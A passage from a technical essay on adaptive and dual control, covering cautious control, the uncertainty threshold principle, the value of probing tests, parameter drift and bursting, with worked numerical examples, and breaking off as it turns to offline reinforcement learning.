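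There is some evidence for that benefit as well. *Evaluation of the effect of vibration nonlinearity on convergence behavior* examined controllers that assume a linear plant on a simulated helicopter whose vibration response was nonlinear and had several minima, and found that caution was important for one of the linear controllers. All of these results come from simulations. The helicopter model in Mookerjee's report is also static, so vibration does not build up from one step to the next. If a controller turns off on such a model, the original vibration remains, which is a much milder failure than turning off on a plant that drifts away.

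### The uncertainty threshold

Learning is impossible if the gain changes completely from one step to the next. *The uncertainty threshold principle* (Athans, Ku and Gershwin, 1977) studies this extreme case, in which new values of a and b are drawn at random from a known distribution at each step. Earlier values then contain no information about later ones, so the controller has no reason to probe the system with a stronger command.

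With an exact a and no price on control, the cautious rule is the best rule for any number of steps. Each step multiplies the expected squared deviation by a²·P/(m² + P) and adds the noise. The long-run cost is finite only if

a²·P / (m² + P) < 1

which is the same as P < m²/(a² − 1). Beyond this threshold, every rule lets the expected squared deviation grow without limit, so no optimal long-run control exists. If a also varies, the condition becomes

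E[a²] − (E[a·b])² / E[b²] < 1

where E stands for the average over the random draws. Ku, Athans and Varaiya (1977), in *The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle*, prove that this is exactly the condition for a linear rule to stabilize the plant in the mean-square sense. Ku and Athans (1977), in *Further results on the uncertainty threshold principle*, extend the analysis to a case with several variables.

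For a = 1.2 and m = 1, the threshold is P = 2.27. Certainty equivalence fails at P = 0.69, so caution more than triples the uncertainty the controller can tolerate. At P = 4, the expected squared deviation grows by 15% per step even under the best rule. Over 20 steps it grows by a factor of 17, compared with about 1,470 if the controller does nothing. An optimal rule exists for any fixed number of steps, but the expected squared deviation under it grows without limit as that number increases.

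Discounting later costs can hide this instability. Ku and colleagues studied this because economists usually discount later costs and use such models, with random parameters to represent unpredictable changes in an economy. With a discount factor γ, an optimal rule exists as long as the growth factor is below 1/γ. The growth factor at P = 4 is 1.15, so with γ = 0.85 the calculation gives a finite cost and an optimal rule, even though the deviation grows forever under that rule. Ku and colleagues therefore recommend checking stability separately. Discounting hides less growth as γ approaches 1, and at γ = 0.99 it hides only growth of up to about 1% per step.

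The threshold also depends on judging the controller by its average squared deviation, which a few terrible runs can dominate. Ranade and Sahai (2017), in *Control Capacity*, generalize the threshold to other measures and express it in bits, as in information theory. An unstable plant creates log₂(a) bits of uncertainty per step, or 0.26 for a = 1.2. For squared deviations, an actuator with a random gain can remove ½·log₂(1 + m²/P) bits per step. At P = 1 this is 0.5 bits, enough to offset the 0.26, but at P = 4 it is only 0.16. They prove that no rule can beat a fixed multiple of x, however it uses past readings, and that additive noise in the plant and the sensor does not change the limit.

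If the gain follows a normal distribution, a controller at P = 4 can easily meet the weaker aim of keeping the deviation within some bound most of the time. Without noise, the cautious rule's command of −0.24·x makes the deviation in a typical run fall by about 19% per step, even though the average of its square rises by 15%. A stronger command of about −0.42·x makes the deviation in a typical run fall by about 35% per step, but the average square then rises by 31%. How cautious the controller should be therefore depends on how much harm the rare large deviations do. No command can guarantee that the deviation stays within a bound, because a normally distributed gain has no upper or lower limit.

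A controller can do much better if it learns something about the gain before choosing each command. Suppose the gain is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1 and changes at every step. Its mean is zero, so the cautious rule sets the command to zero, and for a = 1.2 the squared deviation grows by 44% per step. If the controller learns only the sign of each gain in advance, the best rule makes the expected squared deviation fall by 64% per step.

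Random scaling in the sensor has a similar effect. *When multiplicative noise stymies control* (2016) considers a sensor that multiplies the true state by a random factor with mean 1 and variance σ². It gives a strategy that stabilizes the plant if ½·log(1 + 1/σ²) exceeds log(a). For a = 1.2, the condition again holds when σ² is below 2.27.

### Lost commands are a special case

A link that loses a command with probability p amounts to a random gain, with b = 0 when the command goes missing and b = 1 when it arrives. The mean is then m = 1 − p and the variance is P = p·(1 − p), so m² + P is also 1 − p. The threshold condition becomes a²·p < 1, which is the loss limit of 1/a² from the theorems on lossy links. The cautious rule becomes

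u = −a·(1 − p)·x / (1 − p) = −a·x

The probability cancels, leaving the same full command as the zero rule for lossy links. A command that never arrives does no harm, so a command's strength matters only when it arrives, and then the gain is exactly 1.

Two controllers can therefore face equally hard problems in the long run but need different commands. For a = 1.2, the best command multiplies the expected squared deviation by 0.72 per step, both when half the commands are lost and when the gain is uncertain with mean 1 and variance 1. That command is −1.2·x on the lossy link and −0.6·x with the uncertain gain. If a controller on the lossy link halved its commands because half of them were being lost, the factor would rise from 0.72 to 0.90.

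When some commands are lost and the gain of the others varies, the strength of the command still depends only on the gain of those that arrive, but the limits on loss and variance combine. The plant in this example is stable with either problem alone. With half the commands lost and a gain variance of 1 in the rest, however, the factor is 1.08 and no rule can keep the long-run cost finite.

The controller is right to use full-strength commands here because the next reading is exact and shows what happened. If readings are also lost and commands are not acknowledged, the controller has to weaken its commands, as on the UDP-like links of Schenato and colleagues. It must also correctly identify why a response is weak. When a plant hardly moves, the command may have been lost or the plant's gain may be small. A controller that attributes lost commands to a small constant gain will later push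 too hard.

### Gains that the controller could learn

Ritschel recommends cautious control for plants with constant or nearly constant parameters and calls it unsuitable for time-varying ones in general. This seems to contradict Athans and colleagues, for whom it is optimal when the parameters change at every step. But when each gain is independent of the last, the controller loses nothing by acting weakly, because measuring one gain would not help it predict the next. When the gain drifts slowly, acting weakly forgoes measurements that would stay useful for many steps, while the drift makes the controller's existing estimate less accurate. Turn-off is therefore most likely to persist when the gain drifts slowly. A constant gain is easier to handle because what the controller has learned stays valid, although the helicopter simulations show that a bad start can still stall it.

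According to Klenske and Hennig, when the gain is constant, caution is optimal for the last command of any sequence, because no later command can use what is learned from it. Applying the same rule earlier means choosing each command as if it were the last. This somewhat reduces performance on a plant that settles, but it can be dangerous on an unstable one, where the deviation grows while the controller's commands are too weak to produce the information it needs.

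Caution fails most clearly when the sign of the gain is unknown. In *Adaptive Control*, Åström (1987) uses a plant that adds up its inputs (a = 1 in the one-state model) and may respond in either direction. Any fixed multiple of x that corrects the deviation for one sign of b increases it for the other. If b is equally likely to be 1 or −1, its mean is zero, so the cautious command is also zero. A zero command gives no information about b, so the mean stays at zero and the controller never acts. With a = 1.2, the deviation would keep growing.

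The uncertainty threshold applies only to gains that change at random. With m = 0 its condition fails for any unstable plant, but this does not rule out controlling a plant whose gain has a constant, unknown sign, because the controller can learn the sign. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025) states more generally that when unknown parameters are constant, nonlinear controllers that learn can stabilize plants even if no single fixed linear controller works for all the possible values. In the example with the unknown sign, one command large enough to stand out from the noise would reveal the sign.

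## Theorems on probing: when a test action is worth its cost

When the sign of the gain is unknown, the cautious rule never sends the strong command that would reveal it. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum addressed this problem in 1960 under the name dual control. In his lecture slides, Åström writes that control "should be directing as well as investigating". A test usually pushes the plant away from its target, so it is worthwhile only if the controller can observe the result and use it to improve later control by enough to outweigh the disruption.

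### Using feedback and planning for it

Bar-Shalom and Tse distinguish two kinds of controller that use measurements. A "feedback" controller, such as the cautious rule, uses only the readings it has already received. A "closed-loop" controller also takes into account that more readings will arrive, and that its present command affects how informative they will be. (Most engineers use "closed loop" for both.) It does not have the future readings, but it can use their statistics to calculate how much a reading is likely to improve later commands.

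Planning of this sort is useful only if the command changes the accuracy of later estimates as well as the state. Bar-Shalom and Tse, following Feldbaum, call this a dual effect. Where the separation principle holds, there is no dual effect, so there is no reason to probe. On a link without acknowledgements, there is a dual effect, but it is only a reason to avoid strong commands. When the gain is unknown, the dual effect can also be a reason to use them, because a stronger command makes the estimate of the gain more accurate.

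### A test with a working sensor and with a dead one

The smallest example of probing needs two steps, as Klenske and Hennig point out. Suppose the plant has no noise, x = 1, a = 1.2, and b is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The controller issues two commands. The cost is the sum of the squared deviations after each command, and the commands themselves add nothing to it. Since b averages zero, both cautious commands are zero. The deviation grows to 1.2 and then to 1.44, so the cost is 1.2² + 1.44² ≈ 3.51.

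With a nearly exact sensor, the controller can do much better by starting with a small test of 0.1. The deviation becomes 1.3 if b is +1 and 1.1 if b is −1, so the controller can infer b from the reading. The second command, −1.56 or +1.32 respectively, then removes the deviation. The expected cost is 1.45, the average of 1.3² and 1.1². For a test of size p, the expected cost is 1.44 + p². The information lowers the second-step cost by 2.07, while the test adds only 0.01.

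Now suppose the sensor is dead. The test still adds p² to the cost of the first step, but the second command has to be the same for both signs, so it cannot remove the deviation. The best second command is −1.2·p, which undoes the test and gives a total of 3.51 + p². Leaving the test in place gives 3.51 + 2.44·p². Any test therefore raises the total, and doing nothing is optimal. The controller is exactly as unsure of b as in the case with a working sensor, so uncertainty alone cannot determine whether it should probe.

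Between these extremes are sensors that work badly. Let m be the controller's average estimate of b after the reading, which lies between −1 and 1. The expected cost is then

1.44 + p² + 2.07·(1 − average of m²)

A larger test raises the second term and lowers the third. The table shows the best compromise if the sensor error follows a normal distribution.

| Standard deviation of the sensor error | Best test | Expected cost |
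|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 1.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 2.41 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 3.29 |
| 1.25 | 0.52 | 3.47 |
| 1.44 or more | 0 | 3.51 |

As the sensor gets worse, the best test first grows, because it has to stand out from the error, and then shrinks, because the reading becomes too inaccurate to justify a large test. Once the error's standard deviation s reaches 1.44, the controller should not test at all. For a small test, the average of m² is about p²/s², so the test removes about 2.07·p²/s² of loss and adds p², which is a net reduction only if s² is below 2.07.

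Weak commands and dead sensors both leave a controller with uninformative data, but these figures show why they call for opposite responses. A stronger command improves the data when the earlier commands were too weak, as in turn-off, but only disturbs the plant when the sensor is dead.

When a controller knows when an outage will end, it does better to test just before the sensor returns. If the sensor will miss the next reading but deliver the one after it, the controller can test now or one step later, and the later reading reveals the sign either way. Testing now adds 2.44·p² to the loss, because the plant carries the disturbance through two steps, while waiting a step adds only p².

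### Testing the channel

The controller often has no information about whether the sensor still works. In the example, a test of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the loss whether or not the sensor works, and reduces the loss by 2.07 if it does. The test is worth sending if the chance that the sensor works is above about 0.5%. A small test can therefore be worth sending even when the sensor has probably failed, provided the controller recognises the failure afterwards and stops testing.

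On this plant, it would recognise a frozen sensor without a test, because the deviation grows to 1.2 by itself and a reading that stays at 1 must be wrong. On a plant at rest, a working sensor's reading would also stay constant. In the test house of Pergantis and colleagues, where the thermostat's reading hardly changed overnight, running the air conditioning for a while would have shown whether the reading still responded.

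The result of such a test can be ambiguous. If the temperature reading does not change, the sensor may have frozen, the command may have been lost, or the air conditioner may have broken down. Pinging the sensor does not disturb the system, but it checks only the connection and cannot reveal a frozen reading. To tell a frozen sensor from a broken air conditioner, the controller needs a second source of information, such as another thermometer or a power meter.

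A channel can also lose part of its information. Kjellqvist's *Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional information state* considers a sensor that measures only the size of the deviation, not its direction. Antenna alignment is a practical case, since a weak signal does not show which way to turn the antenna. The controller uses a correction of fixed relative strength, calculated in advance, and learns, forgets and relearns the sign as it goes. The plant is an integrator (a = 1), and Kjellqvist conjectures that no fixed linear controller can stabilise it with such a sensor.

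### How much depends on the answer

In the two-step example, a test is worthwhile only if the sensor error is at most a²·|x|. For x = 1, this limit is 0.25 when a = 0.5, 0.81 when a = 0.9 and 2.25 when a = 1.5. The sign of the gain hardly matters if the plant is already close to its target, or if it settles quickly and so removes most of the deviation by itself.

Bernhardsson (1989), in *Dual control of a first‐order system with two possible gains*, found the same pattern in a more realistic version of the problem. The plant is noisy, a is known, and b can take one of two values. He computed the optimal dual controller numerically for different values of a. For small a the controller never probed, and it probed in a wider range of situations as the plant became more unstable.

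The value of a test also depends on how many steps remain. With ten steps left and a nearly exact sensor, doing nothing on the drifting plant (a = 1.2) gives a total cost of 122, while a test of 0.1 followed by full corrections gives 1.45. On the settling plant (a = 0.9), the two costs are 3.7 and 0.82. As the run gets longer, the reduction in cost from testing grows without limit on the drifting plant but never exceeds about 3.5 on the settling plant.

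The best-known case between settling and drifting is the integrator with an unknown gain. *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain* (1986), by Åström and Helmersson, contains a numerical solution for a constant gain. Åström's slides explain that two numbers are enough to describe the situation: the deviation divided by the standard deviation of the noise, and the estimate of the gain b divided by its own standard deviation. The computer works backwards from the last step and finds the best command for each pair on a grid. Over longer horizons, the best command jumps at certain points, where a slight change in the situation switches it from a weak correction to a strong push. A jump can arise when the expected loss has two low points, one at a cautious command and one at a test, and the second becomes the lower. Probing may therefore start suddenly, and a designer who only strengthens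 the cautious command a little could miss it.

Deliberate tests add little when ordinary commands already reveal the gain. Bar-Shalom and Tse call this kind of learning accidental. Two of their simulated cases, which differ only in the prior mean of the gain, show how much it matters. In both, the plant is stable (a = 0.7) but has a constant offset of 3.5 that the controller should counteract within two steps.

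| Mean of the gain | Cost, cautious | Cost, optimal | First command, cautious | First command, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 12.53 | 12.50 | 2.69 | 2.46 |
| 0 | 24.10 | 17.60 | 0 | 1.67 |

With a mean of −0.5, the cautious controller acts strongly enough to learn the gain, and optimal planning lowers the cost by only 0.3%. The best first command is slightly weaker than the cautious one. With a mean of zero, the cautious controller does nothing and learns nothing, and a test lowers the cost by 27%. Bar-Shalom and Tse found the optimal commands by brute-force simulation. Their dual controller, which approximates the optimum, had a cost of 18.70 in the second case. In a third case, its cost was 15.07, against 14.55 for the cautious controller, so approximating the value of information can be worse than ignoring it.

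The threshold for a useful test has an exact form in Wang, Colin and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Dynamic Programming for Exploration*. Their controller chooses the operating point of a plant whose best setting, −θ, is unknown. Each measurement is θ·u plus noise with a variance of 1. If the estimate of θ has mean zero and variance P, the part of the two-step cost that depends on the first command is

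u² + P / (1 + P·u²)

The first term is the penalty for the test, and the second is the variance that remains after it. A test lowers the sum only if P is above 1, the variance of the noise. The best test is u = ±√(1 − 1/P), which reduces the variance to 1. At P = 4, for example, a test of 0.87 lowers the sum from 4 to 1.75. At P = 0.9, any test would raise the sum, so the controller should not test.

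### Waiting, then testing at random

The calculations so far average over a probability distribution. A minimax controller instead minimises the worst-case cost over all plants and disturbances that the designer allows. Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, derives such a controller for plants with one input, a known response to the state and an unknown gain vector whose sign may also be unknown. The controller can add a random component to its commands until it has enough data, and then it uses certainty equivalence.

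Rantzer's example is a plant with two states that settles along one direction and drifts away along another by 10% per step. The simulation starts close to the settling direction, where exploration is not worthwhile, so the controller does nothing for three steps and learns nothing about the gain. As soon as the plant moves to where the gain matters, at the fourth step, the controller randomises its command once and quickly learns the gain. A controller that does nothing for a while has therefore not necessarily turned off.

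Randomness helps in a worst-case analysis because any predictable push is harmful for one sign of the gain. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* gives an explicit rule for randomizing, although it leaves two inequalities in the proof for a later version. For a single state, the gain is +1 or −1, and the plant multiplies the deviation x by a factor of known size α but unknown sign. While the evidence is weak, the average squared command stays at α²·x², the strength of a full correction, and the evidence determines only the average command. The controller can achieve this by tossing a weighted coin between +α·x and −α·x. Once the evidence passes a threshold of 2·α²·x², the controller always sends the correction that the evidence supports.

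The average of this command shrinks as uncertainty grows, as a cautious command does, but its strength stays the same, so every command still produces informative data. The rule relies on the controller measuring the full state after each command. If the sensor failed, the controller would keep pushing the plant at full strength in random directions.

Whether a controller should act more strongly when it is uncertain also depends on how strictly the designer limits the effect of disturbances. Rantzer's slides, *Dual Control*, use a plant with a = 1.5 and an unknown gain of +1 or −1. The designer sets a limit γ on how much the system may amplify disturbances. With γ = 6.72, certainty equivalence is optimal, and the controller always applies 0.63 times the deviation in the direction more likely to be correct. With the stricter limit of 5.8, it applies about twice as much, 1.3 times the deviation,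 while the evidence about the sign is weak, and returns to 0.63 when the sign is clear.

### When not learning is optimal

A proof that it can be best never to test comes from Jia (2026), in *Sharp Critical Minimax Laws and No-Learning Thresholds in Continuous-Time Adaptive Control*. In the basic model, a controller sets d inputs continuously for a time T. The unknown gains form a vector h, and the ideal input is −h at every moment. The controller observes one noisy signal, whose trend is the product of the gains and the inputs, and the noise has unit strength. The only restriction on the gains is that the vector is no longer than H. Jia proves that sending zero throughout is minimax exactly when

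H⁴·T ≤ d²/2

With one input and H = 0.5, the controller should not experiment in any run of up to 8 time units. With H = 0.25, the limit is 128. Learning about small gains is less worthwhile because ignoring them loses little and the same input reveals less about them. Extra inputs also raise the limit, because a single signal has to provide information about all the gains. The limit with two inputs is four times as long as with one.

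A test helps beyond the boundary, but only slightly at first. For one input, the best possible improvement grows roughly with the fourth power of the distance from the boundary, so halving the distance makes it about one-sixteenth as large. A designer who misjudges a borderline case therefore loses very little in this model.

Repeating a task makes learning more worthwhile. If the controller performs the same task N times, N takes the place of T, and for large N the condition becomes c·N·H⁴ ≤ d²/2. Here H limits the gains themselves, and c is the variance of the task's final cost when the controller does nothing. For any fixed H, a test is worthwhile once the number of repetitions is large enough. For a single task, the boundary depends on the steepest slope of the final cost instead. A controller may then wait without learning anything and run a small experiment only if the state happens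 to reach a point where the slope is close to its steepest. Rantzer's controller waits for a similar reason.

In Jia's model, the state has no tendency to settle or drift on its own, and the final cost cannot be quadratic. The theorem therefore does not justify leaving an unstable plant alone.

### Computing the best test

Exact solutions exist only for small problems. The controller has to plan over every belief it might hold later, and the number of possible beliefs grows very quickly as states and unknown parameters are added. Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, calls the optimal solution computationally intractable and describes the usual alternative, which is to start with a cautious controller and add a term to its objective that rewards accurate estimates. A recent method of this type, in *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026), adds an exploration bonus to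 the standard linear-quadratic calculation because a nearly optimal controller may not generate enough data to identify the system it controls.

Wang and colleagues solve the two-step problem again at every step. In ten-step simulations, this method did well against five standard exploration methods, but they warn that none of these approximations is sure to beat the others over long horizons.

For problems with an unlimited horizon, Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026) prove in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* that two standard algorithms, value iteration and policy iteration, converge to the optimal dual controller if their approximation errors shrink to zero. The proof uses the fact that, for one unknown parameter with estimate m and variance P, the expected value of m² + P after the next reading is the same whatever the controller does. A good test lowers P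 and makes m more likely to move by a corresponding amount. This property keeps the calculation from diverging even though the costs have no upper limit. The proof also discounts later costs and replaces the normal distribution of the surprise in each reading with a simpler one of the same mean and variance. They leave open how far this replacement changes the best policy.

Even an exact calculation depends on knowing the noise level. Suppose the controller in the two-step example assumes a sensor error of 0.1 when the true figure is 1. It sends the test of 0.28 and treats the reading as conclusive, although the reading points to the wrong sign about 39% of the time. The expected cost is then about 4.7, compared with 3.51 for doing nothing. Most of the increase comes from the strong second command based on the reading, since the test itself adds only 0.08.

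### Tests within safety limits

Quadratic costs leave out lasting damage, so a controller whose plant can break must also rule out tests that might break it. In *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026) treat a test's safety separately from its usefulness. Each time their planner revises its route, it generates informative manoeuvres and pairs each with a backup plan for continuing the mission without exploring. It discards pairs it cannot verify as safe, then those whose predicted cost exceeds a fixed exploration budget. From the remaining pairs, it picks the manoeuvre expected to reduce uncertainty most. If no pairs remain, the vehicle keeps to its current plan.

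They apply this to a quadrotor with unknown air drag and a racing car with unknown tyre grip. For the quadrotor, a plan counts as safe only if it works for every parameter value still consistent with the data and every disturbance up to a known limit. For the car, the planner checks randomly sampled values and accepts a small, fixed probability of failure.

On an unstable plant, delay can remove the chance of a safe test. Suppose the plant in the two-step example breaks if the deviation exceeds 1.5, the sensor is exact, and each step adds a disturbance of at most 0.05. A test larger than 0.05 will always reveal the sign, because no disturbance is large enough to hide its effect. The first step takes the deviation to 1.2 before any test or disturbance, so tests of up to 0.25 are safe. If the controller waits one step and no disturbance occurs, the next deviation will be 1.44 and the largest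 safe test will be 0.01, which is too small to be conclusive. Another step without a correction takes the deviation to 1.73 and breaks the plant. Doing nothing is therefore unsafe here, and the controller has to test before the deviation grows too large for a safe and conclusive test.

Naveed and colleagues also assume that the vehicle always observes its full state perfectly. Their guarantees cover a vehicle whose drag or tyre grip is uncertain, but not one whose position sensor fails halfway through an informative manoeuvre. To cover that case, the planner would have to verify that the vehicle can finish or abandon the manoeuvre without further readings.

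## Adaptive controllers that keep learning from uninformative data

An adaptive controller estimates how the system it controls, called the plant, behaves while running, and recalculates its own settings from the latest estimates. Engineers use one when the plant will change too much over time for a fixed controller. Even when its sensor works perfectly, the controller may learn very little, because successful control keeps the signals small and repetitive. If it keeps updating its estimates anyway, disturbances can gradually push them to values that make the loop unstable.

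### Good control with a wrong model

Suppose a controller applies u = −k·x with k = 1 to the plant a = 1.2, b = 1. Each step leaves a − b·k = 0.2 of the deviation. A plant with a = 1.7 and b = 1.5 also leaves 0.2, so with the same noise the two plants produce identical readings and identical commands. No amount of this data can distinguish them. The difference appears only when k changes:

| Controller gain k | Deviation left per step, a = 1.2, b = 1 | Deviation left per step, a = 1.7, b = 1.5 |
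|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 |

An operator who cut the gain to 0.4 as a precaution would slow down the correction on the first plant and destabilise the second.

Data are persistently exciting when they vary enough to identify the plant. For the one-state plant, this means that there is a window length and a positive number α such that, in every window of that length, the sum of (c·x + d·u)² is at least α for all weights with c² + d² = 1. With u = −x, equal weights make every term zero, so the data are not persistently exciting. Using a second gain for a while would be enough to identify the plant. If the fraction of the deviation left after one step is 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.7 at k = 0.5, the only possible values are a = 1.2 and b = 1.

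An adaptive controller changes its gain k whenever its estimates change, but these changes do not always reveal the error in the estimates. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) shows when a hidden error matters. If the objective does not penalize control, the certainty-equivalent gain is a/b, and the only errors that stay hidden multiply a and b by the same factor, which leaves the gain correct. If the objective does penalize control, a hidden error can change the gain.

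With r = 0.52, for example, the controller could settle on estimates of a = 0.83 and b = 0.5 when the true values are 1.2 and 1. The best gain for the false model is 0.73, and at that gain, 0.47 of the deviation remains after each step under both models, so the readings match the false model's predictions. The average cost is only about 5% above the optimum. In the false model, however, the plant settles without control. If the sensor then failed and the controller used this model to decide whether halting was safe, it would halt, and the deviation would grow by 20% per step.

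*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) cites a 1985 proof that such estimates can converge to false values with positive probability.

### Drift

A wrong estimate may also keep changing. The best-known demonstration is by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. They simulated a controller designed for a plant with one state, but the simulated plant had two more states, both fast and well damped, as real machines usually do. The controller adjusted two gains, one on the measured output and one on the reference signal, which is the command given to the plant.

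| Reference signal | Disturbance in the measured output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85·sin(16.1t) | None | Unstable within 20 s |
| 0.3 + 2.0·sin(8t) | None | No instability observed |
| 2 | 0.5·sin(16.1t) | Unstable within 72 s |
| 2 | 0.5·sin(8t) | Unstable within 560 s |
| 0 | 3 | Unstable within 1,120 s |

In the last two runs, the output seemed to have settled with a small steady error, while the feedback gain kept growing. The update rule sums the product of the error and the measured output over time. A disturbance appears in both factors, and its square does not average out to zero, so the sum keeps moving in one direction. Any feedback gain of the right sign would be stable on the one-state plant the designers assumed, but for the simulated plant their equations give a stability limit of about 17, 26 times the gain's starting value.

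Smaller disturbances only delay the failure. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance, so halving the disturbance roughly quadruples that time.

In a commentary printed after the paper, Åström attributes the drift to a lack of information. A constant reference signal can determine only one parameter, and the controller was adjusting two. The pairs of values that fit the data equally well therefore form a line, and disturbances push the estimates along it. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) point out that feedback systems with fixed parameters do not have this slow instability.

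### Bursts

Drift often ends in a burst, a short period of large errors after a long calm one. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, gives a very simple loop that does this. The process is

next y = 1.5·y + 0.9 + u

and the target is y = 1. The controller's model has no constant term, so it can explain the push of 0.9 only by raising its estimate of the coefficient from 1.5 to 2.4. With that estimate, the output is exactly 1 and every prediction is correct. However, the controller now overcorrects, and each step multiplies a deviation by 1.5 − 2.4 = −0.9. With Åström's settings, the resting point becomes unstable once the constant exceeds about 0.95.

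The output then starts to swing. During a large swing the constant matters little, so the readings become informative and the estimate moves back toward 1.5. The swings die out, the estimate starts rising slowly again, and the cycle can repeat without any change outside the loop.

In *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, Anderson (1985) found bursts with several widely used estimation algorithms. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that, in his example, disturbances move the parameters close to the point where each step multiplies a deviation by −1. A single pulse then starts an oscillation, the parameters readjust, and they may settle on another wrong set of values.

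*Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) proves that arbitrarily small disturbances can cause bursts in a wide class of algorithms. The proof relies on a property that designers want, which is that the algorithm finds the true parameters when the data are clean and varied. If the signals are small enough, a small disturbance can make the data look exactly like clean data from a different plant, and the algorithm converges to that plant's parameters. When the signals grow again, the worst-case error depends on the range of parameters the designer allows and does not vanish as the disturbance shrinks.

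His simulation alternates between two phases. For 85 time units, the reference signal is small, and a disturbance of at most 0.5 acts like a spring, pulling the output toward zero. The controller learns to push outward against this pull. For the next 15 units, the pull is gone and the reference signal is ten times as large, but the controller still pushes outward, so the output moves rapidly away from its target before the estimates recover. This burst recurs in every cycle.

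Simulations like these prove that a failure is possible but cannot show how common it is. Rohrs and colleagues chose a frequency of 16.1 radians per second because the plant's response there turns corrective feedback into reinforcing feedback. They also made the reference signal large enough for the instability to appear in a reasonable simulation time. Tsakalis designed his disturbance to mislead the estimator. Estimating a failure rate would require counting bursts per operating hour on plants that were not selected to show them. Åström lists adaptive controllers that worked on paper machines, tankers and an ore crusher, as well as disasters in early flight tests, but this list does not give a rate either.

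### Remedies and what they give up

The simplest remedy is to stop updating when the data are poor. A dead zone does this by ignoring prediction errors below a threshold. In Tsakalis's simulation, a threshold of 0.6 made the bursts much smaller, but the controller left errors it could have learned to remove, and the tracking error reached almost 2 while the reference signal was large. The designer also has to know how large the disturbances can be. If the plant itself changes during a quiet period, a dead zone gives no guarantee about the largest errors, because the estimates stay the same while the true values change.

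Leakage pulls the estimates back toward a chosen value. *MHE under parametric uncertainty* (2023) proposes a related remedy for an estimator whose parameter drifts without limit during quiet periods and causes large errors when informative data return. The method penalises distance from a fixed prior estimate, so the result depends on how good that prior is. If leakage pulls a controller gain of 1.2 toward zero by 1% per step and no new data counteract it, the gain falls below 0.2 after about 180 steps, and the plant with a = 1.2 and b = 1 becomes unstable. A gain known to stabilise the plant is therefore a much safer prior than zero.

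Projection keeps the estimates within fixed bounds. *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients* (2025) points out that this works only if the designer knows suitable bounds. Even with projection, bursts can occur. Tsakalis's bursting controller used it, but the allowed range included unstable settings. When he shrank the range as data came in, the controller still had an initial burst, but later bursts were small and it tracked the reference signal well. This version needs a reliable limit on the disturbances and is also vulnerable if the plant changes. Designers still combine projection with a dead zone, as in *Adaptive Robust Output Regulation of Uncertain Linear Time-Varying Systems* (2026).

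Another option is to add a test signal, which supplies the missing information but also perturbs the plant. Suppose the controller with k = 1 adds random inputs with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the plant noise has a standard deviation of 1. The average squared deviation rises by 9%, and separating the two plants in the first table by three standard errors takes about 400 steps. Unlike an optimal probe, the signal continues even when the information isn't worth the extra deviation. It also has to be strong enough. Annaswamy and Fradkov cite a proof that the estimates stay bounded if the excitation is large enough relative to the disturbance. Frequency matters too, since the reference signal that destabilised the first run of Rohrs and colleagues counts as sufficiently exciting by the usual measure.

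Finally, the system can switch to a fixed controller. The algorithm of Vignola and colleagues starts with a gain that is known to stabilise the plant and returns to it permanently if the estimated model has no usable solution, the calculated gain is too large, or the state leaves a set range. This prevents a bad estimate from destabilising the plant, but the fixed gain may perform worse for the rest of the run. With a = 1.2, b = 1 and no penalty on control, a fixed gain of 1 puts the average squared deviation about 4% above the optimum. This loss is small at each step but keeps accumulating, so the algorithm begins with a short test phase, long enough to make a false alarm very unlikely.

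### Stopping learning and stopping action

All these remedies change how the controller learns, but most of them let it keep acting on every new reading. Stopping learning and stopping action are separate decisions, and adaptive control theory also treats them separately. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), many adaptive controllers have strong guarantees of good regulation that do not require persistent excitation. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) also proves safety without persistent excitation, and requires it only to show that the parameter estimates converge.

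When the readings are accurate but uninformative, the controller can stop learning and should usually keep acting. On the plant with a = 1.2 and b = 1, a fixed gain of 1 removes 80% of any deviation at each step, even if the controller chose that gain using a wrong model. If the controller also stopped acting, the deviation would grow.

A stuck sensor calls for a different response. Suppose the plant is an integrator (a = 1) with b = 1, the true deviation is 1, and the sensor sticks at that value. The controller has the correct a but estimates b, and it sends u = −x/b, using its current estimate. Since the reading never responds, the controller learns that its commands have little effect and makes them stronger. With an update rule like Åström's, this happens over 20 steps:

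| Response to the stuck sensor | Last command | True deviation after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Keep learning and acting | −7.0 | −61 |
| Stop learning, keep acting | −1 | −19 |
| Stop both | 0 | 1 |

Stopping learning avoids about two-thirds of the damage, but the controller is still responding to a false reading. Stopping both learning and acting works here because an integrator stays where it is when left alone. On an unstable plant, the controller would have to keep acting, using a forecast instead of the reading, and it could not rely on a model that fitted the data at only one gain.

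## Conservative and safe reinforcement learning

The adaptive controllers in the last section still received new readings, even if they learned little from them. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner receives no new data. It must produce a policy from a fixed record of past states, actions and rewards, such as hospital treatment logs or human driving data, without trying any actions itself. The usual approach is pessimism, which assigns each action a low estimate of its value, and a lower one when there is less data on that action. Pessimism prevents one serious kind of mistake, but it does not generally make a system act less.

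### Why optimism fails without new feedback

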